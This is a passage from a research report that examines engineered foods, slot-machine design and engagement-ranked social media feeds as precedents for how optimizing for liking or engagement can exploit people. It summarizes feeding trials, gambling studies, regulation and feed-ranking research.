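To test whether merit keeps rising with persuasiveness, a researcher would need many arguments whose merit was established independently of how convincing they are, for example because the answer is already known. The researcher would then check whether the trend continues within the most convincing 1% of arguments, and within the most convincing 0.1%. An overall correlation between merit and persuasiveness could easily miss a problem in that range, and the problem would matter even in a small search, because the most convincing of 64 arguments falls in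 the top 1% about half the time.

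## Engineered foods

Food companies search for recipes by making many versions of a product, asking people to taste them, and keeping the version that scores best. Howard Moskowitz, an experimental psychologist who became an industry consultant, did much to make this systematic. People like a drink more as it gets sweeter, up to a level called the "bliss point", a term Moskowitz popularized. According to Michael Moss's book *Salt Sugar Fat* (2013), Moskowitz's firm prepared 61 formulas for a new flavour of Dr Pepper and held 3,904 tastings in four cities. Ratings barely changed near the bliss point, so the drink's maker could save money by using slightly less syrup without making the drink less popular.

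Sweetness alone is therefore a poor way to build a supernormal stimulus, because it works best at a moderate level, like the thickness of the gull chicks' red rod. Combining sweetness with other qualities seems to work better. *The battle over “food addiction”* describes research in which adding sugar made people like fatty foods more, and their liking kept rising with the fat content.

Few natural foods are rich in both fat and carbohydrate. In 2018 Alexandra DiFeliceantonio and colleagues showed people pictures of snacks that contained mostly fat, mostly carbohydrate, or both, and had them bid for the snacks. People bid more for the snacks with both, even though the others were equally familiar, equally well liked and equal in calories. However, Perszyk, Hutelin and colleagues (2021), in *Fat and Carbohydrate Interact to Potentiate Food Reward in Healthy Weight*, found the effect only in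 people of healthy weight. This is hard to reconcile with the view that the combination causes obesity, unless years of eating such food dull the response.

Tera Fazzino and colleagues gave these combinations a numerical definition in 2019. They collected foods that earlier papers had described as especially palatable, analysed their nutrients, and set thresholds for three kinds of "hyper-palatable" food. *The Nutrition Facts of Comfort Foods in the United States* restates them:

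| Combination | Typical foods | Thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Fat and sugar | Desserts | Over 20% of calories from fat and over 20% from sugar |
| Fat and sodium | Meat dishes | Over 25% of calories from fat, and at least 0.30% sodium by weight |
| Carbohydrate and sodium | Breads, salty snacks | Over 40% of calories from carbohydrate, and at least 0.20% sodium by weight |

*Nutrients or processing?* classified 46.8% of the 2,665 items in a British diet survey as hyper-palatable. *Examination of hyper-palatable foods and their nutrient characteristics using globally crowdsourced data* (Jun, Knowles and Fazzino, 2025) found that hyper-palatable foods in 17 countries exceeded the thresholds by 70% to 229%.

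The physician David Ludwig calls the concept circular in *Are ultra-processed foods too tasty?* (2026), because researchers define these foods by nutrient combinations linked to overeating and then explain the overeating by how palatable the foods are. The objection is fair, but defining the foods by nutrients at least lets researchers test the effect by varying the share of such foods in a diet and measuring how much people eat.

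### What the feeding trials found

Most feeding trials have compared diets by their degree of processing. ABC News' *Is it the food or how it's processed?* (2026) traces the category "ultra-processed" to a 2009 proposal by the Brazilian researcher Carlos Monteiro and colleagues. The category covers industrial products made with ingredients or processes that a home kitchen could not duplicate. These products now make up more than half of the American diet.

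*Ultra-processed diets cause excess calorie intake and weight gain* (Hall, Ayuketah et al., 2019) reports the best-known trial. Twenty adults lived in a research hospital for four weeks, eating an ultra-processed diet for two weeks and an unprocessed one for two weeks, in random order. The researchers matched the meals for calories, sugar, fat, sodium and fibre, served about twice as much as anyone needed, and told people to eat as much or as little as they liked. People ate 508 kcal a day more on the ultra-processed diet and gained 0.9 kg, while they lost 0.9 kg on the unprocessed diet.

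Yet participants rated the two diets about equally pleasant, and their ratings of hunger and fullness hardly differed. The engineered food seems to have delayed the point at which they felt they had eaten enough. If people overeat such food because it tastes better than anything in nature, participants should have rated that diet as more pleasant.

The gap was also not constant. Intake on the ultra-processed diet fell by about 25 kcal each day. One day a week, people stayed in a sealed chamber for metabolic measurements and ate from a separate menu. On those days they ate almost the same amount on both diets (2,651 and 2,627 kcal), so either the chamber or the menu removed the effect.

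Hamano, Sawada and colleagues (2024) gave overweight men in Tokyo an ultra-processed diet for one week and a non-ultra-processed diet for another (*Ultra-processed foods cause weight gain and increased energy intake*). The men ate 813 kcal a day more on the ultra-processed diet, which Nestle (2024) attributes to less chewing. Only nine men finished the trial, according to Biolayne's *Chewing less, gaining more*, so the exact figure deserves little weight.

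*Ultraprocessed or minimally processed diets following healthy dietary guidelines on weight* (Dicken, Jassil and colleagues, 2025) reports a longer trial with 55 overweight staff of a London hospital, who normally got about two-thirds of their calories from ultra-processed food. The trial compared a minimally processed diet of home-style cooking with an ultra-processed diet of healthier ready meals and breakfast cereals. Each diet lasted eight weeks and followed British dietary guidelines. People lost weight on both, 2.06% on the minimally processed diet and 1.05% on the ultra-processed one. They rated the flavour of the minimally processed diet lower, and all ten who quit during a diet were on that one. Taste may influence which foods people stick with more than it influences how much they eat at a sitting.

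### What explains the extra calories

The main suspected cause of overeating is energy density, the number of calories per gram. Hall and colleagues' two diets matched on energy density only when drinks were counted. The ultra-processed meals had so little fibre that the researchers dissolved supplements in drinks, which lowered that diet's average. Without the drinks, the ultra-processed meals had 1.96 kcal per gram and the unprocessed meals 1.06.

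Slides from the National Academies summarize a 1998 experiment that isolated the effect of energy density by secretly varying it in six lean men's food. Over two weeks at each level, the men ate 2,420 kcal a day at 0.85 kcal per gram, 3,060 at 1.3, and 3,860 at 1.75. By these figures, they ate about a fifth less food by weight at the highest level than at the lowest, a reduction far too small to offset twice the calories per gram.

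Hall's second trial separated energy density from hyper-palatability. People spent a week on each of four diets:

| Diet | Calories per gram, without drinks | Calories from hyper-palatable foods |
|---|---|---|
| Minimally processed | 0.99 | 53% |
| Ultra-processed, low in both | 1.01 | 55% |
| Ultra-processed, energy-dense | 1.90 | 56% |
| Ultra-processed, high in both | 1.95 | 74% |

Hall's *Unraveling the Mechanisms of Ultra-processed Foods* (2024) presented interim results for 18 people, with gaps in daily intake between diets of about 1,000, 630, 200 and 170 kcal. The three smaller gaps add up to the largest, so presumably 1,000 kcal separates the first diet in the table from the last, and the steps down the table are 170, 630 and 200 kcal. On that reading, energy density accounts for 63% of the gap, the additional hyper-palatable food for 20%, and everything else about ultra-processing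 for 17%. Neither of the smaller effects was statistically significant. In October 2025, Hall told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he was still writing up the full results (*This scientist studies ultra-processed foods. Here’s what he eats in a day*, 2025).

Eating speed also affects how much people eat. Forde, Heuven and colleagues (2025), in *Eating rate has sustained effects on energy intake from ultraprocessed diets*, gave 41 Dutch adults two ultra-processed diets for two weeks each. The diets were equally well liked and had the same energy density, but one consisted of foods that take longer to chew. People ate 369 kcal a day less on this slower diet, and the effect did not fade over the two weeks. The faster diet contained more fat, but the difference was still 310 kcal a day after adjusting for that.

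That is a large effect compared with the 508 kcal difference in Hall's first trial, and energy density could also explain most of that difference. The two explanations overlap, since softness and energy density both let people take in calories quickly. *Ultra-Processing or Oral Processing?* puts the rate in Hall's first trial at 48 kcal a minute on the ultra-processed diet and 31 on the other. But faster eating is not essential to the effect, because Hall's second trial found large gaps in intake with no significant difference in eating rate.

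Newer trials mostly suggest that processing itself explains little of how much people eat. *The Influence of Ultraprocessed Food Consumption on Energy Intake in Emerging Adulthood* (2025) describes 27 people aged 18 to 25 who ate fixed amounts of two diets with the same energy density, one of them ultra-processed, for two weeks each, and then ate freely from a buffet. The ultra-processed diet had no overall effect on how much they ate at the buffet. Participants under 22 ate more after it, but that analysis was exploratory.

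Some evidence supports the other side. In *Even when calories and nutrients match, ultraprocessed foods trigger a larger insulin surge*, Dolan (2026) reports a trial in which an ultra-processed meal raised insulin more than a whole-food meal with nearly identical nutrients. This result fits Ludwig's own theory that rapidly digested carbohydrate brings hunger back within hours, but it does not by itself show that people went on to eat more.

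### Is "ultra-processed" a sound category?

In June 2026 a review in *Science* by a group that included Forde found that five trials gave only weak support for an effect of processing apart from nutrients and texture, according to the University of Liverpool's *Experts highlight limits of evidence from ultraprocessed food trials* (2026). The biochemist Jules Griffin replied, in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to Perspective piece on ultra-processed foods*, that soft texture is one of the proposed reasons people overeat ultra-processed foods. He also noted that large observational studies still link these foods with heart disease and death after adjusting for sugar, salt, saturated fat and fibre. In the same collection, the nutrition scientist Gunter Kuhnle misstates the London trial's main result by citing it as showing no difference between the diets.

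The category works as a rough warning, but it includes whole-grain bread, yogurt, tofu and infant formula and excludes a home-baked cake. It is also flawed as evidence for the argument from precedent, because it describes how a company made a product but not what the company was optimizing for. None of these trials compared foods that a company had adjusted using taste tests with similar foods that it had not.

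The most powerful factor may have been a by-product. Hall explains that manufacturers remove water to extend shelf life, which concentrates the calories. Ludwig adds that many typical products date from the low-fat era, when the US government asked the industry for 5,000 reduced-fat items and companies replaced the fat with starch and sugar. Still, foods that people eat quickly and in large amounts sell well, so competition would tend to keep them on the market, whatever the original reason for making them.

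### The food addiction dispute

In December 2025 San Francisco's City Attorney sued several food companies, alleging that they had knowingly marketed addictive products. The usual measure of food addiction is the Yale Food Addiction Scale, a questionnaire that adapts the criteria for drug addiction, such as loss of control and continued use despite harm. In pooled surveys, about 14% of adults score above its threshold. Animal experiments also suggest that some foods can be addictive. In the addiction study that cites the cuckoo chick, most rats given a choice between cocaine and water sweetened with saccharin, which has no calories, chose the sweetened water.

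That is a clear exploit, but people can prefer one reward to another without depending on it. No one has identified an ingredient that acts on people as nicotine does. When Valerie Darcey, Hall and colleagues (2025) scanned the brains of 50 adults after a milkshake high in fat and sugar, they found no significant average rise in dopamine, though the scans could have missed a small one. Ludwig points out that people often binge on rather bland foods, such as bread and popcorn.

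The questionnaire probably identifies people who have lost control of their eating. The stronger claim, that certain foods are addictive in the way drugs are, remains unproven. The argument from precedent doesn't depend on this claim, since Hall's volunteers overate by hundreds of calories a day without any sign of addiction.

### How far the precedent carries

A food company measures liking and sales, neither of which accounts for health. It can finish a round of taste tests in days and vary sugar, fat, salt and texture almost independently. Customers bear most of the harm, usually decades later, so the limit Yudkowsky saw for computer games, that a ruined player stops paying, hardly applies. On four of the five questions, food is therefore close to an ideal case for a search that finds exploits.

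Even so, engineered foods can exploit appetite only up to a point. Hall's volunteers left almost half of the ultra-processed food they were offered. *Time to revisit the passive overconsumption hypothesis?* reanalyses the data from that trial and argues that people do respond to the calories in energy-rich meals. People also tire of any one taste, and Dicken and colleagues rotated their menus to prevent this. According to Moss, the makers of successful soft drinks and snacks also delay this boredom, by avoiding a single dominant flavour.

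Dietary knowledge offers limited protection against engineered foods. Dicken and colleagues report that fewer than 0.1% of British adults follow all of the national guidelines, and nearly 70% follow less than half of them. Price and convenience partly explain this, so the figures do not measure temptation alone.

The strongest defence against engineered foods so far has been drugs that suppress appetite. In a 2021 trial of one such drug, semaglutide, people lost about 15% of their weight in 68 weeks, compared with 2.4% on a placebo, though people who stop taking it tend to regain much of the loss. Such a drug can work even against foods that nobody has invented yet, because it reduces a person's response to food in general. A similar defence against bad arguments would have a greater drawback, since a person who became harder to convince of everything would also reject more of what is true.

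## Slot machines

A slot machine pays prizes at random, but over a very long run it returns a fixed share of everything players bet, often around 90%, which the industry calls the "return to player". A designer can change the sounds, the speed and the pattern of prizes without changing that share. In the V + N model, the financial value V of a bet then stays the same, so a search for whatever keeps people playing can only raise N. This makes slot machines a cleaner case than food, although people who play for fun may get something from N as well.

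### How the machine picks and displays an outcome

A modern slot machine contains a random number generator, a program that runs continuously through about 4.3 billion values at roughly 1,000 a second. When someone presses the button, the machine converts the program's current value into reel positions (Pisklak, Yong and Spetch, 2019, *The Near-Miss Effect in Slot Machines*). The spinning that follows is only a display, and practice does not improve the odds.

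The conversion also lets designers separate what the reels show from the odds of winning. Inge Telnaes patented a method for this in 1984. On a reel with 22 equally likely positions, one of them holding the jackpot symbol, that symbol would stop on the payline, where it counts, on 4.5% of spins and just above or below it on 9.1%. If the program instead chooses among 64 equally likely numbers, with one assigned to the jackpot symbol and five to each of the two positions beside it, the symbol stops on the payline on 1.6% of spins and just above or below it on 15.6%. With three such reels, the chance of a jackpot falls from 1 in 10,648 to 1 in 262,144, while the player sees more near misses.

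Speed matters because the return to player applies to each bet, not to the money a player brings. A player who bets $100 once on a machine that returns 95% has $95 left on average. If she keeps betting whatever she has left, she has an average of about $49 after 14 rounds in total. At $1 a spin and a spin every six seconds, she would lose the same $51 on average in less than two hours. Larger bets make the losses much faster. The Productivity Commission's *Gambling* (2010), an Australian government inquiry, found that a person playing intensively could easily lose $1,500 an hour.

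Each spin has the same chance of winning, whatever came before. Psychologists call this a random-ratio schedule of reinforcement, and critics of social media often compare its feeds to one. Such a schedule makes quitting hard because a losing streak carries little information. If one spin in five wins on average, the next ten spins will all lose about 11% of the time. Pisklak and colleagues trained pigeons on a random-ratio schedule and then stopped the food. The birds pecked about 570 to 780 more times on average, depending on the condition.

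### Near misses

In a game of skill, a near miss is a useful cue. A basketball player whose shot hits the rim has learned something about how to throw the next one. But on a slot machine, a near miss such as two cherries and a lemon predicts a future win no better than any other losing combination.

Clark, Lawrence and colleagues (2009) tested how people respond to near misses in *Gambling Near-Misses Enhance Motivation to Gamble and Recruit Win-Related Brain Circuitry*. Forty volunteers played a two-reel game in which one spin in six won 50p, two in six were near misses that stopped one position away from a win, and the rest missed by more. Players found near misses less pleasant than other losses, but reported a stronger desire to continue after them. The desire increased only when players had chosen the winning symbol themselves, which suggests that they took the near miss as a sign of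 growing skill. The effect was modest and came mainly from spins in which the reel stopped just past the winning position, after which the desire to continue was 0.18 standard deviations above a player's own average.

When Clark and colleagues scanned 15 other people, near misses raised activity in some of the brain areas that responded to wins. This happened even when the computer had chosen the symbol, although near misses in that condition hadn't made the first group keener to play. This kind of brain activity is therefore a poor substitute for measuring how long people play.

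Few experiments have measured whether near misses keep people playing, and Pisklak and colleagues found the results inconsistent. The most cited experiment, by Kassinove and Schare, gave players near misses on 15%, 30% or 45% of spins and then stopped all wins. The 30% group played 10.3 more spins on average, against 5.9 and 6.7 for the others. But the number varied so widely within that group that a few persistent players may have produced the difference, and later attempts to repeat the finding mostly failed. Another well-known experiment, by Côté and colleagues, put a near miss before every win during training. Unlike on an ordinary slot machine, a near miss then meant a 75% chance of winning on the next spin, so players had good reason to continue after one.

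Pisklak and colleagues then ran their own test with 178 students. After 300 rounds the wins stopped and were replaced by either extra near misses or extra losses of another kind. The two groups did not differ significantly in how long they kept playing. However, the game had cost 5 cents a round and paid 40 cents one time in five, a return of 160%, so the students had learned that playing was profitable. The method may also be insensitive. In a further experiment, pigeons learned to peck at a light that signaled food, but seeing the light did not make them persist longer once the food stopped.

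So near misses make people say they want to keep playing, but nobody has shown convincingly that near misses actually keep them playing. Papers such as *Investigating Outcome Types and Betting Strategies in Roulette* still present the 30% figure as established fact.

### Losses disguised as wins

Newer machines let people bet on many lines across the screen at once. A player who bets 5 cents on each of twenty lines spends $1. If one line pays 30 cents, the machine plays music and flashes its lights, although the player has lost 70 cents. Researchers call this a loss disguised as a win.

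Dividing the bet among many lines makes these outcomes common. Suppose each line pays 30 cents on 5% of spins, independently of the others, and there are no larger prizes. With twenty lines, at least one pays on 64% of spins, but the player comes out ahead only if four or more pay, which happens on 1.6%. The expected loss per dollar is the same as with one line. Lines on real machines share symbols, so they are not independent and the numbers are less extreme. Still, *Losses Disguised as Wins Affect Game Selection on Multiline Slots* reports that people who play the maximum number of lines get more disguised losses than real wins.

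The same paper describes a 2010 experiment in which Mike Dixon and colleagues measured how much novice players sweated, a common sign of arousal. The response to disguised losses was about as large as the response to wins, and both were larger than the response to ordinary losses. In another of Dixon's experiments, described in *The Impact of Sound in Modern Multiline Video Slot Machine Play*, the response grew with the size of a win, so the amount does affect arousal. A disguised loss may resemble a small win, which is the most common kind.

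Much of the effect of disguised losses seems to come from the sound. Scarfe, Stange and Dixon (2020), in *Measuring Gamblers’ Behaviour*, had people play a realistic simulator that followed disguised losses with either the usual cheerful sound or a negative one. Players normally pause after a win before they spin again. With the negative sound, their pauses after disguised losses became more like those after plain losses.

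A loss disguised as a win, where the payout is smaller than the bet, is the slot machine feature closest to a misleading argument. The screen displays both amounts accurately, and anyone can subtract one from the other. Some players still count the spin as a win because the machine presents it as one and the next spin is a few seconds away. Near misses may distort memory in a similar way. *The Effect of Losses Disguised as Wins and Near Misses*, a systematic review, cites two studies in which players who had experienced near misses reported more wins. These are small false beliefs about a game, and they are easy to correct.

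### What the designers were looking for

The anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll spent years interviewing machine designers, casino managers and gamblers in Las Vegas for her book *Addiction by Design* (2012). Designers told her that they aimed for "time on device", meaning how long a player stays at a machine. Casinos could measure this because loyalty cards recorded each customer's play, and they soon removed games that did badly. Designers were therefore searching for games that kept people playing, with recorded responses and quick feedback to guide them.

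The choice of measure helps explain the many small payouts. If a machine took $100 in a few large losses, people would go home early. If the twenty lines in the example above were independent, spreading a $1 bet over them would make the swings in a player's balance about 4.5 times smaller than putting the whole dollar on one line. The balance then falls steadily and few people run out early, so the casino gets a longer session for the same expected loss per spin.

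Many of the heavy players Schüll met no longer expected to win. They wanted to stay in what they called "the zone", an absorbed state in which they forgot about time, money and their worries, and one of them said that a big win could break it. Psychologists call this state "dark flow" (*Dark Flow, Depression and Multiline Slot Machine Play*). The comparison with ideas is limited because a bad argument has to change what someone believes, while a person in the zone keeps playing despite knowing that the house wins in the end.

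Schüll's fieldwork is good evidence of what the industry wanted and what its heaviest customers felt. It can't show how much any one feature contributed, because she had no comparison group playing a plainer machine.

### Who is harmed and who pays

Most people who gamble do not become addicted. Tran, Wardle and colleagues (2024), in *The prevalence of gambling and problematic gambling*, pooled surveys from 68 countries and territories and estimated that 46.2% of adults had gambled in the past year and that 1.41% gambled in a way that caused serious problems. The rate of problematic gambling was 15.8% among people who played online casino games or slots. A conference poster by Tran (2024) gives a rate of 8.1% for gaming machines in general. Part of the difference between games surely arises because people who already gamble heavily are likely to seek out the fastest ones.

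A minority of players supplies a disproportionate share of gambling revenue. The Productivity Commission estimated that about 15% of the 600,000 Australians who played machines weekly were problem gamblers, and that problem gamblers supplied around 40% of the money spent on machines. The review *Gambling consumption and harm* cites a study of online accounts which estimated that people with gambling problems supplied over 70% of online casino revenue. It warns that such studies use different measures, and that big spenders and problem gamblers overlap only partly. In one population survey, 29% of the highest spenders had a gambling problem.

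Yudkowsky's limit on addictive games affects a casino only after a player's savings are gone, and by then the casino may have earned more from her than from dozens of occasional visitors. The Productivity Commission concluded that any measure that reduced harm from the machines would also reduce the industry's revenue.

### What limits have done

Norway had about 19,000 slot machines in 2001, many of them in grocery stores and shopping centres. The government stopped them from accepting banknotes in July 2006 and removed them altogether a year later. From 2009 the state operator installed about a fifth as many terminals of a new kind, which required a personal card and enforced a limit on losses. Engebø, Torsheim and Pallesen (2021), in *Regulatory Measures' Effect on Gambling Participation*, followed the change through twice-yearly telephone surveys:

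| Took part in the past year | 2005–2007 | 2008–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Slot machines or the new terminals | 18.7% | 1.5% |
| Foreign gambling websites | 3.6% | 4.2% |
| Bingo halls | 1.7% | 2.3% |
| Any gambling | 82.1% | 76.3% |

Most of the former slot players did not switch to other forms of gambling, which suggests that people don't have a fixed appetite for it. Few of the people called agreed to be interviewed, but a drop from 18.7% to 1.5% is too large for the low response rate to explain.

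The effect on people with gambling problems is less certain. *Gambling Behaviour and the Prevalence of Gambling Problems in Adult EGM Gamblers* (2009) surveyed 1,293 former machine players before and after the removal and found fewer gambling problems, less gambling even among the most active players, and no sign of an illegal market. A follow-up by the Norwegian research institute SINTEF compared 2007 with 2009 and found no significant change among people with a gambling problem. The first study ended within months of the removal, so heavy gamblers may have found substitutes later. Science Norway reports that slot players fell from a majority of those seeking treatment to a third, which could mean that they had moved to substitutes or that many had recovered.

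Britain capped bets on online slots at £5 a spin from 9 April 2025, and at £2 for people aged 18 to 24 from 21 May. The Gambling Commission's *Market overview* (2026) compares the first quarter of 2026 with the same quarter a year earlier, before the caps. Players' losses on slots rose by 12%, to £773 million, and the number of spins rose by 7%, to 25.1 billion. The number of sessions rose by 18% and the average loss per session fell from £4.01 to £3.82, though some operators had changed how they measured session length.

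Dividing the losses by the number of active accounts in the Gambling Commission's *Gambling business data on gambling to March 2026* (2026) gives a more reliable comparison, in which the average monthly loss per account rose from about £51 to £54. This rise is only weak evidence against the £5 cap. Players lose about 3p per spin, so if the games keep 5% of each bet, the average bet is around 60p, well below the cap. The cap could have helped the few who used to bet £20 at a time without changing the average much. The Gambling Commission expects the first findings of a formal evaluation by the end of 2026.

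Neither policy isolates the effect of the features that designers refined. Norway changed the number of machines and their design together, and a cap on bets doesn't change the music or the near misses. British design rules provide a closer test of those features. In 2021 the Gambling Commission set a minimum of 2.5 seconds per spin for online slots and banned celebrations of disguised losses. Its *Assessment of online games design changes* concluded that people appeared to play less intensively afterwards, even as slots grew more popular. According to the law firm Wiggin, the ban on these celebrations expanded to other online casino games in January 2025.

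*Gambling Commission Sets Limits for New Gaming Machines From June 2027* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that, from that date, new machines in British casinos, betting shops and arcades must offer limits on time and losses. They must also show players their net position, meaning how much they have won or lost overall. Machines already in use are exempt. The display subtracts bets from payouts, a calculation that losses disguised as wins discourage players from making themselves.

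## Engagement-ranked feeds and moral outrage

A social media feed picks posts for each user separately, and again on each visit, whereas a slot machine runs the same program for everyone. Most large platforms rank posts by expected engagement, such as clicks, replies, shares and viewing time. Critics say this favours moral outrage, which is anger at a perceived wrong, usually with a wish to see someone blamed for it.

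Critics of engagement-ranked feeds claim that ranking shows people more outrage than they would otherwise see, that people do not want it, and that it changes what they believe. The evidence for the first claim is good. Whether people want to see outrage seems to depend on its target, and the measured effects on beliefs are small. The effects on beliefs matter most for this report, because a feed that holds people's attention without changing their beliefs is a precedent for optimized entertainment rather than optimized ideas.

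### How a feed chooses posts

Facebook's feed starts from the posts of a user's friends, groups and followed pages, minus any posts that break its rules. According to Meta, Facebook's owner, the system then uses thousands of signals, such as what the user has liked before, to predict how the user will respond to each post. Twitter's system worked in much the same way, and in April 2023 it predicted ten kinds of response, including retweeting, replying and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*).

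The program multiplies each predicted probability by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ

Here pᵢ is the probability that this user will take action i on this post, and wᵢ is the number of points the company assigns to that action. Posts with the highest scores appear first. The user's actions then become training data for later predictions.

In 2018 Facebook changed its ranking weights to favour what it called meaningful interactions. A CNN story carried by KEYT gives the values from an internal note. A like earned 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without added text earned 5, and a reply to an event invitation earned 15. A "significant" comment, message or reshare earned 30, with a comment counting as significant if it had at least about five different words. Reactions, which included the angry face, earned more than likes because Facebook took them as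 a sign that a post had made a stronger emotional impression (Nieman Lab, 2021).

Suppose the program is comparing a friend's holiday photos with a friend's angry political post. The probabilities below are invented, but the point values are Facebook's.

| Action | Points | Holiday photos | Angry post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 20% | 5% |
| Emoji reaction | 5 | 4% | 6% |
| Reshare without text | 5 | 0% | 2% |
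| Significant comment | 30 | 1% | 3% |
| **Score** | | **0.70** | **1.35** |

The angry post scores almost twice as high as the photos, although the photos would draw more responses in total. If every action counted for one point, the photos would score 0.25 and the angry post 0.16. Comments make up two-thirds of the angry post's score, and "you should be ashamed of yourself" adds as many points as a kind comment of the same length.

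The note also included an adjustment for closeness. Facebook could halve the total when two people only belonged to the same group, and multiply it by 0.3 when they were strangers. The same angry post would then score 0.675 from a fellow group member, just below the photos, and 0.405 from a stranger. This example is a simplification, because the note set weights for a metric and the live feed used many more predictions, but it shows how much the ranking of posts depends on a few numbers that a company can change quickly.

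If the user comments on the angry post, the program will predict a higher chance of comments on similar posts. Raising that probability from 3% to 4% adds 0.30 to the next such post's score, which is more than the photos gain from all their expected likes. The formula has no term for anger, but it ranks angry posts higher if this user tends to comment on them.

A food company can change its recipe, but a feed mostly chooses among posts that people have already written. The writers can see which of their posts do well and produce more like them. They are therefore also searching for what does well, and their search gives the ranking program new variations to choose from.

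### Do feeds show more outrage?

Ranking by engagement will favour outrage only if people respond to it more than they respond to other posts. Brady, Wills and colleagues tested this in *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks* (2017), using 563,312 tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change. They counted "moral-emotional" words, such as "hate", that appear in both a dictionary of moral terms and a dictionary of emotional terms. Each additional such word predicted 19% more retweets for gun control, 17% for same-sex marriage and 24% for climate change. The increases multiply, so at 20% a word, a tweet with three such words would get about 73% more retweets than one with none.

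The emotions that spread varied by topic, although people often cite this result as proof that outrage spreads. In tweets about same-sex marriage, each negative moral-emotional word predicted 13% fewer retweets, while each positive one predicted 92% more. Most people tweeting about the subject at the time were pleased about it. Anger was associated with more sharing of tweets about climate change and less sharing of those about same-sex marriage. Sadness was the only emotion with a consistent effect, and it reduced sharing. People seem to have passed on whichever moral emotion suited the mood of the topic, mostly to others who shared their politics.

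Later attempts to repeat the finding gave mixed results, as Milli and colleagues note. Jason Burton and two colleagues showed in 2021 that a model counting the letters X, Y and Z in a tweet predicted its spread about as well as the moral-emotional model did. They argued that very large datasets will produce significant correlations for almost anything. A meta-analysis by Brady and Jay Van Bavel in the same year still found an average effect, though a smaller one. The evidence suggests that moral-emotional words are associated with somewhat more sharing in some settings.

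Hostility towards political opponents may be a better predictor of engagement. *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* (Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden, 2021) examined posts by news organizations and members of the US Congress. Users shared posts about the opposing party about twice as often as posts about the author's own party.

Users also learn to express outrage from the feedback they get. *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, by Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues, analyzed 12.7 million tweets from 7,331 Twitter users. When a user's outrage drew more likes and retweets than usual, that user expressed slightly more outrage the next day. Doubling the feedback predicted a rise of 2% to 3%. In two experiments on a simulated platform, people who received likes for choosing outraged messages came to choose them more often, which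 supports a causal explanation. Feedback made less difference in politically extreme networks, where outrage was already common and people seemed to follow the local norm.

None of this isolates the effect of the ranking algorithm, since users choose whom to follow and may follow angry people. Milli and colleagues addressed this problem by auditing Twitter in February 2023. They had 806 users install a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown them. At the same time, they used Twitter's data service to get the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each user followed. The users then rated all the tweets in random order, without being told which list each came from.

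The ranked tweets expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies, by 0.24. Among political tweets alone, the difference in anger was 0.75. These differences are large, given that both lists were for the same person at the same moment. The audit may understate the effect of ranking, because years of ranked feeds had already influenced whom people followed and what those accounts wrote.

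An experiment on another platform, Bluesky, supports the same conclusion. Bluesky lets outsiders build their own feeds, so the researchers could write the ranking program themselves instead of guessing at a company's. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) reports that Brady and colleagues randomly assigned 2,000 users to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 US election. The engagement-ranked feed showed users about 37% more moral outrage and political content than a chronological feed before the election, and nearly 80% more after it. The random assignment makes this the cleanest evidence on exposure so far, although Bluesky's users lean left and the researchers' program only imitated those of larger platforms.

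### Do people want it?

Milli and colleagues also asked users whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one. Users rated the ranked tweets slightly higher than the chronological ones overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated the ranked political tweets lower, by 0.18. Twitter had found in internal tests that ranking made people spend more time on the site, so for politics at least, time spent was a poor guide to what people said they wanted.

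The researchers then re-sorted each user's twenty or so tweets by these answers and kept the top ten. The new list was less angry and less partisan, but nearly all of the fall in hostility came from dropping tweets that attacked the user's own side. Tweets attacking the other side remained about as common as before. This suggests that users object mainly to outrage at their own side, though they might choose differently if they had more than twenty tweets to choose from.

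In *Moral Outrage Porn* (2020), the philosophers C. Thi Nguyen and Bekka Williams start from phrases such as "food porn" and "real estate porn", which describe pictures of meals or houses that people enjoy without consuming the calories or taking on the mortgage. They define moral outrage porn as representations of moral outrage that people engage with mainly for gratification, without the usual burdens of being outraged, such as finding out what happened or doing something about it. The definition depends on how people use a post, so the same post can be porn for one reader and useful news for another.

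Nguyen and Williams think enjoying outrage is worse than enjoying pictures of kitchens, because it gives people a reason to adopt whichever moral beliefs produce the most satisfying outrage. These tend to be simple beliefs with clear villains. If they are right, a feed can change beliefs without presenting any argument, because readers adjust their own beliefs to get more satisfaction from outrage. Their case is philosophical, and nobody seems to have measured how often people do this. Still, it explains the pattern in Milli and colleagues' re-sorted lists better than the view that users just dislike anger.

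404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) reports a study by Ziv Epstein and colleagues of 715 Americans who used X (formerly Twitter) in autumn 2024. Posts from accounts the participants followed tended to match the values they reported in a questionnaire, but the posts that X's algorithm was most likely to amplify tended to conflict with those values. Replies made up just 6.8% of interactions, yet they seemed to have an outsized influence on the algorithm. Users often replied to posts they disagreed with, and the algorithm then showed them more such posts.

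That study was observational, so it could not prove the loop, but Nikita Bier, formerly X's head of product, largely confirmed it. He said that the prediction of replies had contributed most to "ragebait", posts designed to make people angry. He also said that X had since multiplied that prediction's weight by 15 for friends' posts, which cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. This change resembles Facebook's 2018 closeness multipliers. Facebook had also cut the weight of the angry-face reaction to zero by September 2020. According to The Washington Post, people then saw less misinformation and graphic violence and used the site as much as before.

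Other studies find a gap between what people respond to and what they say they value. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) let people rank their feeds by values they had chosen, and the resulting order was uncorrelated with the platform's. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults clearly distinguished news that draws engagement from news that an ideal feed would put first. Stated preferences also have a weakness, because people may describe the reader they would like to be. The young adults also considered what other people ought to see.

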